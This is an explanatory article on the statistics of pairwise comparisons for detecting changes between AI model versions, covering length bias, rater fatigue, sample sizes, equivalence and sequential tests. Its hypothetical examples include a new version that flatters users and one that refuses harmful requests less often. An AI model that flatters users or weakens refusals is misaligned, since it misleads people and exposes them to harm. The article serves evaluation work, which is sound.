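Suppose the new version's answers are always 100 words longer and win 60% of comparisons in a balanced test, so the log-odds of winning are about 0.4. The new version might be better by 0.4, with a judge unaffected by length. The versions might be equally good, with a judge that adds 0.4 for every 100 extra words. Or the new version might be worse by 0.4, with a judge that adds 0.8. All three explanations predict the same votes.

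Collecting more comparisons doesn't help to estimate $w$. In 48 sets of comparisons, Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that every value of $w$ fitted equally well, and that the largest sets contained no more information about $w$ than the smallest, despite having 26 times as many comparisons. Order bias doesn't have this problem because a developer can show the same answer in both slots, whereas each answer has only one length.

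Statistical corrections for length get around this by adding an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to length. They can work well when the assumption is true. LLMBar, a test with human labels, includes pairs in which the worse answer is superficially more attractive. On one subset of these pairs, correcting GPT-4o-mini's verdicts for length and formatting raised their agreement with the labels from 58% to 86%, although the researchers used human labels to fit the correction. On SummEval, where people gave longer summaries higher scores, the judge identified 52% of the best summaries before a correction made without human labels and 43% after it. In simulations, correcting for length began to do harm when the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup.

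One way to isolate a judge's preference for length is to write the same content at two lengths. Quality is then equal, so any remaining preference reflects length. The researchers did this by adding authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to factual statements. In a separate check on pairs of equal quality, GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated answer every time, but judges penalized obvious filler. Judges may therefore prefer answers that seem more substantial, which word count measures only roughly.

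Another option is to collect a few reliable labels and use the correction only if the corrected result agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one. With ten or more labels, this rule never applied the correction in 6,000 trials where length was a real sign of quality. But even with 40 labels, it applied the correction in only 59% of the trials where that would have helped.

### When controlling for style hides the change

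These methods treat style as a nuisance, but a change in style may be what the developer wants to detect. Suppose a new version adds 15 words of praise for the user to the start of half its answers and is otherwise identical to the old one. When asked which answer is more flattering, raters pick the new version in 90% of the pairs with praise and 50% of the rest, or 70% overall. If the developer then controls for length by keeping only pairs of equal length, the figure drops to 50%, because this removes every pair that contains the praise.

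A length correction can also hide weaker refusals. A refusal often takes two sentences, while instructions for something dangerous may take a page. If the new version complies more often, its answers to harmful requests will be longer, and the correction may attribute some of the raters' judgments about harm to word count.

Whether to control for style depends on the question. Controlling for length makes sense when the extra words are only padding and a developer wants to know whether the new version reasons better. If the question is whether anything has changed, a difference in length counts as a change and shouldn't be corrected away. For flattery, warmth or missing warnings, the wording is the behavior under test, so the uncorrected result should be the main one.

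The developer can still investigate why raters preferred the new version. To test the effect of the praise, for instance, an editor could delete it from a sample of the new version's answers, and raters could compare the edited and original texts in both orders. Since the texts would otherwise be identical, a consistent preference for the originals would show that raters reward the praise itself.

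## How do fatigue and disagreement among raters limit detection?

Over a long session, raters' attention may fade and their standards may shift, which makes small differences between versions harder to detect. Raters also disagree with each other, so a thousand judgments from ten people usually give far less information than one judgment each from a thousand people.

### Tiredness in tasting and in reading

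A taster can seem tired for several reasons. In sensory adaptation, a receptor exposed to a constant stimulus stops registering it. Sidel et al., in *Sharper methods of sensory analysis*, note that removing the stimulus may bring recovery, except in cases of fatigue. In carry-over, one sample affects how the next one seems. A bored taster could still perceive a difference but stops trying. A taster's criterion for reporting a difference can also drift, so that one too small to report in the morning gets reported in the afternoon.

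Carry-over, boredom and drift can all affect people who rate text. A rater may find an answer cold because the previous one was effusive, click without reading after 80 pairs, or gradually become stricter about what counts as flattery. Sensory adaptation hardly matters, because reading doesn't dull the senses the way salt dulls taste. Readers may also get used to a style and stop noticing it, which resembles adaptation but is a matter of attention.

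Even with food, more tasting does not always reduce sensitivity. In *The 2-out-of-5 and the triangle test have similar sensitivity*, 14 trained participants judged iced tea with two sugar levels, in sets of three or five.

### How one sample changes the next

O'Mahony and other sensory scientists studied carry-over with water and very dilute salt water. A triangle test can contain one salty sample and two of water, or one of water and two salty ones. Thurstone's basic model predicts the same score for both, but O'Mahony and Odbert (1985), in *A Comparison of Sensory Difference Testing Procedures*, confirmed that people do better when the salty sample is the odd one. They proposed that the difference between salt and water depends on what was in the mouth before. They measured how well people told the two apart after various rinses and used the results to predict which versions of the test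 would be easier, a method they called sequential sensitivity analysis. Adaptation did not completely explain the pattern.

*Probabilistic Models for Sequential Taste Effects in Triadic Choice* (Ennis and O'Mahony, 1995) built carry-over from earlier samples into a Thurstonian model. Accounting for only the sample tasted immediately before was enough, though the study had just four participants. Carry-over can have a large effect. In *Taste discrimination by the 3-AFC method* (Dessirier et al., 1999), either kind of triad could be much easier than the other, depending on the rinses used between samples. Sequential sensitivity analysis predicted this, but a Thurstonian model with unequal noise did not.

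Lee and O'Mahony (2007), in *Difference test sensitivity*, found effects of rinsing that existing models could not fully explain, and suggested that besides carry-over on the tongue, people contrast samples mentally. Readers could also contrast answers this way. Showing two answers side by side probably limits carry-over within the pair, because the rater can reread both, but the previous pair may still influence the rater's judgment.

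Earlier samples can also help. In *The Warm-up Effect as a Means of Increasing the Discriminability* (O'Mahony, Thieme and Goldstein, 1988), people performed better on a triangle test after tasting the two products alternately. A developer could likewise show raters labeled answers from both versions first, but the test would then measure what raters can detect when they know what to look for.

### Evidence from people who label text

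It is well documented that a rater's score for one text is affected by the text before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analyzed translations that workers had scored in batches of 100, on a 100-point scale. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the difference only to 0.12, because they all saw the translations in the same order.

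In a side-by-side comparison, the previous pair would probably shift a rater's judgments of both answers in the same direction, so much of this effect should cancel out. But Mathur and colleagues also found that when workers chose which of two events happened first, giving one answer lowered the odds of giving it again by about 40%. The analysis controlled for the correct answer and excluded workers who always gave the same one. Similarly, a rater who has picked the left-hand answer several times may feel that it is time to pick the right-hand one.

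The evidence on long sessions is thinner, and it doesn't all point toward fatigue. Among the reliable translation scorers, carry-over was about three times as strong in the first third of a batch as in the last, probably because they were still learning to use the scale. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), people labeled up to 50 tweets for offensive language and then the same tweets for hate speech, or did the two tasks in the reverse order. They called 59.0% of tweets offensive when that task came first and 54.4% when it came second. The paper suggests fatigue as a possible reason for lower quality in the second half but doesn't test it. People may instead judge offensive language more leniently after looking for hate speech.

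Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana over more than two months. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the students also gave the same label in longer and longer runs, a possible sign of boredom. But the later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students increasingly labeled the same tweet on different days. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labeled within a minute and 0.65 on those they labeled more than a day apart. Agreement that high on a subjective task could mean that the students copied one another's labels, so the early figures may be too high.

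One experiment did use side-by-side comparisons of chatbot answers. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that raters making simple binary choices had a self-agreement of 0.73 when they repeated some comparisons a week later, and that quality fell by 0.08 per hour. Only five raters took part, and the paper doesn't define the quality measure. None of these studies measured how d′ between two model versions changes during a session.

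A rater's standard can drift from day to day, even without fatigue. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label uses of antithesis in research papers, including which uses they found annoying. When 80 examples were repeated without warning, one annotator kept the same label for 61 and the other for 67. The second annotator called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, labeled on a different day, although the rate was steady within each batch. If a developer gave a rater all the old version's answers on Monday and all the new version's on Tuesday, a shift like this could look like a change in the model. A forced choice between two answers reduces this risk somewhat, because the rater applies the same day's standard to both. Ties and "same or different" judgments are more vulnerable to drift, because they depend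 on how large a difference the rater requires.

### The cost of inattention

Suppose a rater guesses on a share $g$ of trials and judges the rest normally. If the true win rate is $p$, the developer will observe

$$p_{\text{obs}} = (1-g)\,p + \frac{g}{2}, \qquad \text{so the margin is } (1-g)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

If raters guess on 20% of comparisons, the margin shrinks by a fifth, so the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.56. For a d′ of 0.2, the developer needs about 760 comparisons instead of 490. A bored rater who always clicks on the left has the same effect as one who guesses, provided the developer randomizes the order.

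Other tired raters keep trying but read less carefully, which adds noise. If the standard deviation of the noise rises by a quarter, d′ falls from 0.2 to 0.16, and the number of comparisons needed again rises by a factor of about 1.56. But this noise includes variation between answers, which tiredness doesn't affect. If the rater's own inconsistency accounts for half of the original variance, its standard deviation would have to rise by 46% to increase the total standard deviation by a quarter.

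Easy pairs can help a developer tell guessing from noise. When d′ is 3, an attentive rater chooses correctly 98% of the time. This falls only to 96% if the rater's judgments become a quarter noisier, but to 89% if the rater guesses on 20% of pairs. The translation study included checks of this kind. Each batch of 100 contained ten deliberately damaged translations, ten human translations and ten repeats. Workers rejected for poor quality showed about six times as much carry-over as the reliable ones.

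### Fatigue and a fixed order of prompts

Fatigue that builds up during a session does more damage when every rater sees the prompts in the same order. Suppose each rater judges 100 pairs, and the share of guesses climbs steadily from zero to 40%. If attentive raters would choose the new version 70% of the time on every topic, it will win 69% of the first 20 comparisons and 63% of the last 20.

If the questions about medicines come last, the developer may conclude that the update changed those answers less than the others. Detecting a small change at the end of a session would take about 2.4 times as many comparisons as with attentive raters, compared with 1.1 times at the start. Recruiting more raters would not remove the difference between topics, because they would all be tired by the time they reached the questions about medicines.

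Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns carry-over into independent noise. This also spreads fatigue evenly over the prompts, but it can't restore the sensitivity lost to fatigue.

### Many judgments from few raters

A rater who dislikes emoji will vote against them again and again, so the second vote tells the developer less than the first. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two judgments by the same rater, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of one judgment. The variance of the total over $m$ judgments is then

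$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of judgments by it gives the number of independent judgments that would be equally informative. With 20 judgments per rater and a $\rho$ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the judgments are only as informative as just over half as many independent ones. The table shows 1,000 judgments divided among different numbers of raters, with the same $\rho$.

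| Raters | Judgments each | Design effect | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.95 | 513 |
| 10 | 100 | 5.95 | 168 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50.95 | 20 |

However long ten raters work, their judgments can never be worth more than $10/0.05 = 200$ independent ones.

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' individual win rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points when the average is 50%. In the earlier example of raters split evenly over effusiveness, $\rho$ is about 0.71, and 20 judgments from one rater provide little more information than one.

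The beta-binomial model describes this variation. It gives each rater a personal probability of choosing the new version, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The rater's choices then follow the binomial distribution with that probability. Averaging over all possible raters gives the probability that a rater chooses the new version $x$ times out of $m$:

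$$P(X=x) = \binom{m}{x}\frac{B(\alpha+x,\ \beta+m-x)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. The average win rate is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The spread between raters is $\gamma = 1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$, which is the same quantity as $\rho$. A $\gamma$ of zero means that all raters share one probability, and a $\gamma$ near 1 means that each rater almost always makes the same choice. The statistical package behind sensR's *Beta-binomial and chance-corrected beta-binomial models for over-dispersed binomial data* can estimate both quantities from raters' scores. Its chance-corrected version suits discrimination tests, where nobody should do worse than guessing in the long run. In a preference test, a rater may consistently favor the old version, so the standard version is more appropriate.

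Raters can differ in ability as well as taste. In Angulo, Lee and O'Mahony (2007), *Sensory difference tests*, neither a more sensitive group nor a less sensitive group showed extra variation in 2-AFC tests, but the combined data showed significant extra variation ($\gamma$). After a warm-up made the less sensitive group more sensitive, the combined group showed no extra variation.

Lee and O'Mahony (2006) warn in *Sensory Difference Testing* that ignoring such variation can cause extensive false alarms. With a design effect of 1.95, a nominal 5% risk in a one-sided test becomes about 12%, and with 5.95 it becomes about 25%. These figures apply to claims about raters in general, such as "most users prefer the new version". A sample of ten raters with strong tastes could by chance include seven who like the new tone. But if the two versions are identical and their order is random, no rater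 can consistently favor one, so an ordinary binomial test can still be valid as a test for any difference at all, provided each comparison uses fresh answers.

### How many people should judge each pair?

Several judgments of the same pair of answers also give the developer overlapping information. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) found that even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common metrics. They fitted simulations to real ratings, including ratings of toxic and offensive posts, then compared a near-perfect model with a slightly degraded one. With 1,000 items, a test based on the average error needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance.

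That doesn't mean a developer should show every pair of chatbot answers to 25 people. The average error depends on how far each model's scores are from the human average, so noise in that average affects it. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings. Their simulations also ignored which rater gave which response, so they leave out the clustering described above.

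The arithmetic for a win rate points the same way. With $N$ pairs, $K$ raters per pair and a fixed total of $T = NK$ judgments, the variance of the win rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rater}}^2}{NK} = \frac{K\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{rater}}^2}{T}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{pair}}^2$ is the variation between pairs and $\sigma_{\text{rater}}^2$ is the variation between judgments of one pair. The result is smallest when $K$ is 1, so new pairs are better than repeated judgments if both cost the same. Repeated judgments are still useful when the developer has a question about a particular answer, such as whether people agree that it is dangerous.

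### LLM judges as instruments

LLM judges do not get tired or bored, and if each call contains only one pair, the previous pair cannot influence the next verdict. But as in the last row of the table, a thousand calls to one judge can measure that judge's preferences precisely while revealing little about anyone else's.

Repeated calls also tend to reproduce the same errors. In the summary comparisons described earlier, GPT-4o-mini rarely changed its verdict on an identical prompt but often did when the summaries swapped places. A majority vote over repeated calls in one order would have left nearly all of that order bias. Using several different judges may help, but only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

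An LLM judge may also detect differences that people miss. If a change has a d′ of 1 for the judge and 0.2 for users, the new version will win 76% of the judge's comparisons and 56% of the users'. The reverse can happen if people dislike a patronizing tone that the judge ignores, or if an expert would catch an error that the judge misses because it would make the same one.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking an LLM judge in two stages, using a statistical method from educational testing. The researchers first make trivial changes to the judge's instructions, such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and check whether its scores still measure quality in the same way. If the scores do, the researchers compare the judge with people. For each, they estimate the gap in underlying quality between the answers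 scored highest and lowest, then divide the judge's gap by the human one. A ratio far from 1 means the judge's scores cover a narrower or wider range of quality than people's scores do.

That method uses scores for individual answers. For paired comparisons, a developer could give the judge and a group of people the same few hundred pairs, then calculate d′ for the judge and for the group. If the judge's d′ is much larger than the group's, a win in its comparisons may reflect a change that users would barely notice, and if it is much smaller, the judge could miss a change that users would see at once.

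## How many comparisons are needed?

A developer needs about 1,050 comparisons to detect a true win rate of 55%, and about 26,000 to detect one of 51%. With far fewer comparisons, an even result can't show that the versions are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

### The sample size formula

Suppose a developer collects $n$ decided comparisons. If the versions don't differ, the observed win rate averages 50% across repeated tests, with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. In a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm risk, the developer concludes that the versions differ when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%.

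Now suppose the true win rate is 50% plus a margin $\delta$. The observed rates center on the true one, and their standard deviation is nearly the same as before. For the test to have a power of 90%, the true rate must lie 1.28 standard deviations beyond the threshold, because a normal variable falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean only 10% of the time. The margin must therefore satisfy

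$$\delta = (1.96 + 1.28)\,\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{(1.96+1.28)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}.$$

| True win rate | Margin | d′ | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.36 | 263 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1,050 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 0.07 | 6,600 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 0.035 | 26,300 |

Detecting a margin half as large takes four times as many comparisons, because noise shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With 263 comparisons, the standard deviation of the observed win rate is about 3.1 percentage points. Halving it to about 1.5 points takes 1,052 comparisons.

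The constant 2.63 depends on how strict the test is. The earlier figure of 490 comparisons for a d′ of 0.2 is for a one-sided test with 80% power. A two-sided test with 90% power needs about 830.

The formula counts only decided comparisons. If raters call a fifth of the pairs a tie, the developer needs about 1,310 pairs to get 1,050 decisions. Counting ties as half-wins doesn't change this total, because it reduces both the margin and the noise. If each rater judges many pairs, the developer must also multiply the total by the design effect.

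A developer with a fixed budget can solve the formula for the smallest margin that $n$ comparisons will detect with 90% power. This margin is $1.62/\sqrt{n}$, or about 7 points for 500 comparisons. *SceneSmith* (2026), which describes a system that generates indoor scenes, reports this kind of limit for its human evaluation. With about 3,000 judgments divided among 14 comparisons, the study could detect win rates of 63% or more with 95% power. Detecting win rates of 53% to 55% would have required 6 to 18 times as many judgments.

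### How large are real margins?

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* applies the formula to votes on Chatbot Arena, where 34 pairs of models had at least 200 decided votes each. The median margin was 0.32 (a win rate of 82%), which takes only 26 votes to detect. But six of the 34 pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less.

The paper says that margins this small require 500 or more judgments. That figure comes from the median margin of the six pairs, 0.072. It is a fair estimate for a typical close pair, but some of the six would need fewer. For example, the paper's formula gives 263 judgments for a margin of 0.10.

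Developers comparing versions of one model will probably face small margins more often than 17.6% of the time. The Arena pairs were different models, and according to the paper, clear contests tend to attract more votes, which makes them more likely to reach 200 votes. In other data, margins were 0.10 or less in 14% of 5,016 comparisons of generated images and in 41% of 66 pairs of models that wrote code. Many of these margins are rough estimates because the data include comparisons with as few as ten votes.

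The paper recommends planning a test with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In its example, one model wins 56% of 50 votes. The estimated margin is 0.06, so the test needs about $2.63/0.06^2 \approx 731$ votes. If the true margin is 0.06, a test with 500 votes has about 77% power, so it would miss the difference nearly a quarter of the time.

The weak point of this plan is that a 50-vote pilot gives an imprecise estimate of the win rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 69%. Within that range, a true win rate of 69% would take only 73 votes to detect, while one of 50.5% would take more than 100,000. A developer would do better to decide the smallest change worth knowing about and plan the test around that.

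### Choosing prompts to save votes

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* proves that when the difference between versions could be in any type of prompt, no plan can do much better in the worst case than spreading judgments in proportion to how common each type is. Concentrating on revealing prompts therefore can't be relied on to reduce the number of judgments much. If a plan neglects questions about medicines, for example, the whole difference might be in those questions, and the test would be likely to miss it.

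When the difference is concentrated in a few types of prompts, the developer can improve the chance of detecting it by judging a few response pairs for every type, then using the remaining votes on the types with the largest margins. When the paper tested this by replaying recorded votes, it didn't help on Chatbot Arena, where differences were spread widely. On MT-Bench, it raised average power across 15 pairs of models from 6.7% to 8.1%.

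In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the prompts and earlier votes and predict which prompts would produce a clear preference. Across three datasets, their test needed fewer votes with prompts chosen this way than with randomly selected prompts in 57% to 59% of trials. Choosing prompts where the two answers shared the least wording did worse than random selection.

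Their test also adjusts for how it selects prompts, so its result still applies to the original mix. If a developer picked prompts that tend to reveal differences and reported the raw win rate, that rate would describe a different mix and probably exaggerate the difference between the versions.

### What a null result shows

Suppose 100 comparisons split exactly 50–50. The 95% confidence interval for the new version's win rate runs from 40% to 60%, so the new version could be clearly better or clearly worse. If its true win rate were 45%, a test of this size would fail to detect the difference about six times in seven.

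Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence that nothing changed. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched a psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles, almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, say this mistake is still widespread across the sciences.

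An equivalence test can show that a difference is smaller than a limit the developer sets in advance, though no finite test can show that it is exactly zero. The most common method uses two one-sided tests. With a limit of 5 points, one tests the hypothesis that the true win rate is 45% or lower, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher. If the developer can reject both hypotheses, they can conclude that the true rate is between 45% and 55%. Each test can have the full false-alarm risk of 5%, because the true rate can't be beyond both limits at once.

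An equivalent method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies between the limits. A difference test and an equivalence test can each succeed or fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Comparisons | Observed win rate | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 41.8%–58.2% | No | Not shown |
| 1,100 | 50.5% | 48.0%–53.0% | No | Yes |
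| 1,000 | 56% | 53.4%–58.6% | Yes | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 52% | 51.2%–52.8% | Yes | Yes |

The last row can occur because a large test can detect a difference that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on puzzles in English and Korean. For twelve models, equivalence tests showed that the English and Korean scores were within 10 points of each other. Four of the twelve also showed a significant difference between the two languages, of at most 4.8 points.

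### The cost of showing equivalence

When the versions are truly equal, the number of comparisons needed to show that the win rate is within $m$ of 50% is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2}{4m^2} \approx \frac{2.71}{m^2}.$$

The first 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm risk of each one-sided test. The second comes from the 90% power, which leaves a 10% risk of failing to show equivalence. That risk splits into 5% on each side because the observed win rate can be too high or too low. The developer needs about 1,080 comparisons for a limit of 5 points and about 6,800 for a limit of 2 points.

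Even a small real difference makes equivalence harder to show. A true win rate of 52% is well within the 5-point limit, but it reduces the power of a test with 1,080 comparisons from 90% to about 63%.

Christensen gives a similar example for a duo-trio test, in which raters say which of two samples matches a reference. The tester wants to show that fewer than a third of people can tell the products apart, so the true share of correct answers must be below 66.7%. With 100 trials, the test succeeds if 58 or fewer answers are correct. When the products don't differ, it succeeds 96% of the time. When a fifth of people can tell them apart, the true share is 60%, and the test succeeds only 38% of the time, even though a fifth is below the limit of a third.

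That example would be a poor model for a safety test, because its limit is so loose that a hundred trials are enough only if the tester is willing to ignore a large change. In a duo-trio test, 66.7% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, a difference at which raters in a 2-AFC test would pick the right sample 86% of the time. Even the "small" difference has a d′ of about 1.1, larger than most of the differences discussed here.

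For a harmful quality such as flattery, the developer may care only about an increase. One of the two tests is then enough to show that raters would pick the new version as more flattering no more than 55% of the time. This takes about 860 comparisons if the versions are equally flattering.

### Setting the limit

Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule for choosing the limit, because the choice depends on the consequences of acting on the result. They recommend that researchers state the limit prominently and justify it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original. None had a numerical limit set in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible" instead of a number.

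Lakens suggests that researchers with no other basis for choosing a limit should use the smallest effect their resources allow them to detect. That would be a bad rule for a safety decision. With 100 comparisons, the smallest limit that gives 90% power is about 16 points, so a developer with a small budget could declare two versions equivalent when raters might prefer the old one almost two thirds of the time.

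If the new version blatantly flatters users in a tenth of its answers and is otherwise unchanged, raters asked which answer is more flattering will pick the new version's answer 55% of the time. A limit of 5 points could therefore allow blatant flattery in nearly one answer in ten. A developer who finds that unacceptable needs a tighter limit or another kind of test.

### Equal win rates and changed answers

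An equivalence test on the win rate supports only a claim about average preference. In the earlier example, the new version became much worse at questions about medicines but still won 500 of 1,000 comparisons. Collecting 100,000 comparisons with the same mix of prompts would give a more precise estimate of the overall win rate, but that estimate would still be close to 50% and would not reveal the worse answers about medicines.

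Singh found the same kind of cancellation in test scores. Singh made 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals on sets of questions with right answers. In 145 of these, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145, they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, the compressed model newly failed 17% of 198 questions and newly passed exactly as many. Gains and losses cancel in a win rate for the same reason, although it measures preferences rather than right answers.

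### When more trials mean less power

In a small test, adding a few trials can reduce power. The earlier 20-trial flattery test has 42% power for a rater who would pick the new version 70% of the time. With 18 trials, the power is 53%.

This happens because scores are whole numbers, so the tester can't set the false-alarm risk to exactly 5%. With 18 trials, a guesser gets the required 13 correct answers 4.8% of the time. With 20 trials the requirement rises to 15, which a guesser reaches only 2.1% of the time. The longer test is therefore stricter than it needs to be, which reduces its power.

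Adding a few trials can lower a test's power even when the test already has hundreds. For a triangle test with a d′ of 0.9, Christensen calculates a power of 80.2% with 297 trials but 77.4% with 300. A tester needs at least 318 trials to be sure that a few more won't push power below 80%. A developer should calculate the exact power for a small test's planned size and for nearby sizes before settling on one.

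### Looking at the results early

A developer who checks the win rate as votes arrive and stops as soon as the difference is significant raises the risk of a false alarm, because each look is another chance for one. Looking once halfway through and again at the end raises a nominal 5% risk to about 8%, and ten equally spaced looks raise it to about 19%. Adding votes to a test because its first result was almost significant causes the same problem.

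In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and examined it 200 times as the scores came in. Standard methods with a nominal 5% risk of error produced at least one false result about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of comparisons and test once. If the developer wants the option to stop early, they can plan a few tests along the way and use a stricter threshold for each. With five equally spaced tests, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at each one keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5%.

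Anytime-valid tests let the developer check the results as often as they like. Many of them work like a bet. In one such test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and stakes 10% of their money on the new version in every comparison, so a win multiplies the money by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. If the versions are evenly matched, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every vote and report that the new version is better once the gambler has $20.

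To cover both directions, a second gambler bets on the old version, and raising the target to $40 keeps the total risk at 5%. If the true win rate is 55%, the first gambler needs about 740 comparisons on average to reach $40, fewer than the 1,050 in a fixed test. But the number varies widely, and roughly one test in five would need more than 1,050. If the versions are equal, probably neither gambler will ever reach the target, so the developer still needs to set a maximum number of comparisons.

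A poorly chosen stake delays detection but doesn't increase the risk of a false alarm. A gambler who expects a large difference and stakes 30% each time will tend to lose money if the true win rate is 55%, even though the new version is better. Khosravi and Huo average the winnings of several gamblers with different stakes. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, whose test is for paired votes, adjust the stake using earlier votes.

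### Testing many behaviors

Suppose a developer tests 20 behaviors, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and none of them has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent, and somewhat lower if they are related. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same questions. Comparing every pair took six tests, and at least one gave a false alarm 19% of the time, compared with 26% for independent tests. On real scores from six models, 5 of the 15 pairwise differences looked significant, but only 3 remained so after correction for multiple comparisons.

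The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed risk by the number of tests, so each of the 20 p-values must be below 0.25%. The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, until one fails. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) uses it when testing whether models' refusal rates change with the wording of a prompt. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *SceneSmith* uses for its 28 tests, is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences.

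All these corrections make real changes harder to detect. With 1,050 comparisons per behavior, the Bonferroni correction for 20 tests reduces the power to detect a 55% win rate from 90% to 59%. Restoring 90% power takes about 1,850 comparisons per behavior.

In safety testing, missing a real change can do far more harm than a false alarm, which may only mean running another test. A developer could therefore use the uncorrected tests as a first screen and repeat any significant result with new prompts. If none of the 20 behaviors has changed, the screen will flag one on average, and the second test will confirm it only 5% of the time. If both tests have 90% power to detect a 55% win rate, a real change of that size will pass both about 81% of the time.

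A developer who wants to show that none of the 20 behaviors has changed by more than 5 points needs all 20 equivalence tests to succeed. The developer would falsely claim safety only if the tests wrongly succeeded for every behavior that had changed too much, so each test can keep its 5% risk of error without a correction for multiple tests. But requiring all 20 to succeed reduces power. With 1,080 comparisons per behavior and no real changes, each test succeeds 90% of the time, but all 20 succeed only about 12% of the time if they are independent. Raising that 12% to 90% takes about 1,970 comparisons per behavior, or more than 39,000 in total.

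## Why are rare changes so hard to detect?

Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate of a harmful behavior from 0.1% to 1% of ordinary prompts. To detect the change, a developer needs about 130,000 comparisons if raters judge which version's answers are better, but only about 1,400 answers from each version if each answer is checked for the behavior.

### A few real votes among coin tosses

The first figure assumes ideal raters, who always reject a harmful answer in favor of a harmless one and otherwise choose evenly. If the behavior's frequencies are $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$, the old version's win rate is

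$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}}}{2} = 0.5 + 0.0045 = 50.45\%.$$

Only half of the difference adds to the old version's win rate, because it would have won half of those pairs anyway. With a margin of 0.0045, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 130,000 comparisons for 90% power.

In about 99% of these comparisons, neither answer is harmful, so the winner is random and the result adds noise without any information about the behavior. In 1,400 comparisons, the harmful answers give the old version about 6 more wins than an even split, while the standard deviation due to chance is about 19 wins. The test would detect the change about 6% of the time, only slightly more often than it would raise a false alarm if nothing had changed.

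Yet the same 1,400 pairs contain about 14 harmful answers from the new version and one or two from the old. A developer who counted them would usually notice the difference. The number of answers needed from each version is

$$n \approx \frac{10.5\,[f_{\text{new}}(1-f_{\text{new}}) + f_{\text{old}}(1-f_{\text{old}})]}{(f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})^2},$$

where 10.5 is $(1.96+1.28)^2$, for the same false-alarm risk and power as before. Counting is cheaper because a harmless answer always scores zero, whereas a vote between two harmless answers can go either way.

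The gap widens as the behavior becomes rarer. If both frequencies fall tenfold, counting takes about ten times as many answers, but voting takes a hundred times as many comparisons. The last column is for a scorer that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers.

| Rise in frequency | Comparisons | Answers per version, perfect scorer | Answers per version, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1,300 | 130 | 150 |
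| 0.1% to 1% | 130,000 | 1,400 | 4,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 13 million | 14,000 | 280,000 |

Real raters would make the comparisons even less sensitive. If they overlooked half of the harmful answers and split evenly on those pairs, the margin would halve and the developer would need about 520,000 comparisons. A behavior that raters enjoy, such as flattery, might make the new version win more often.

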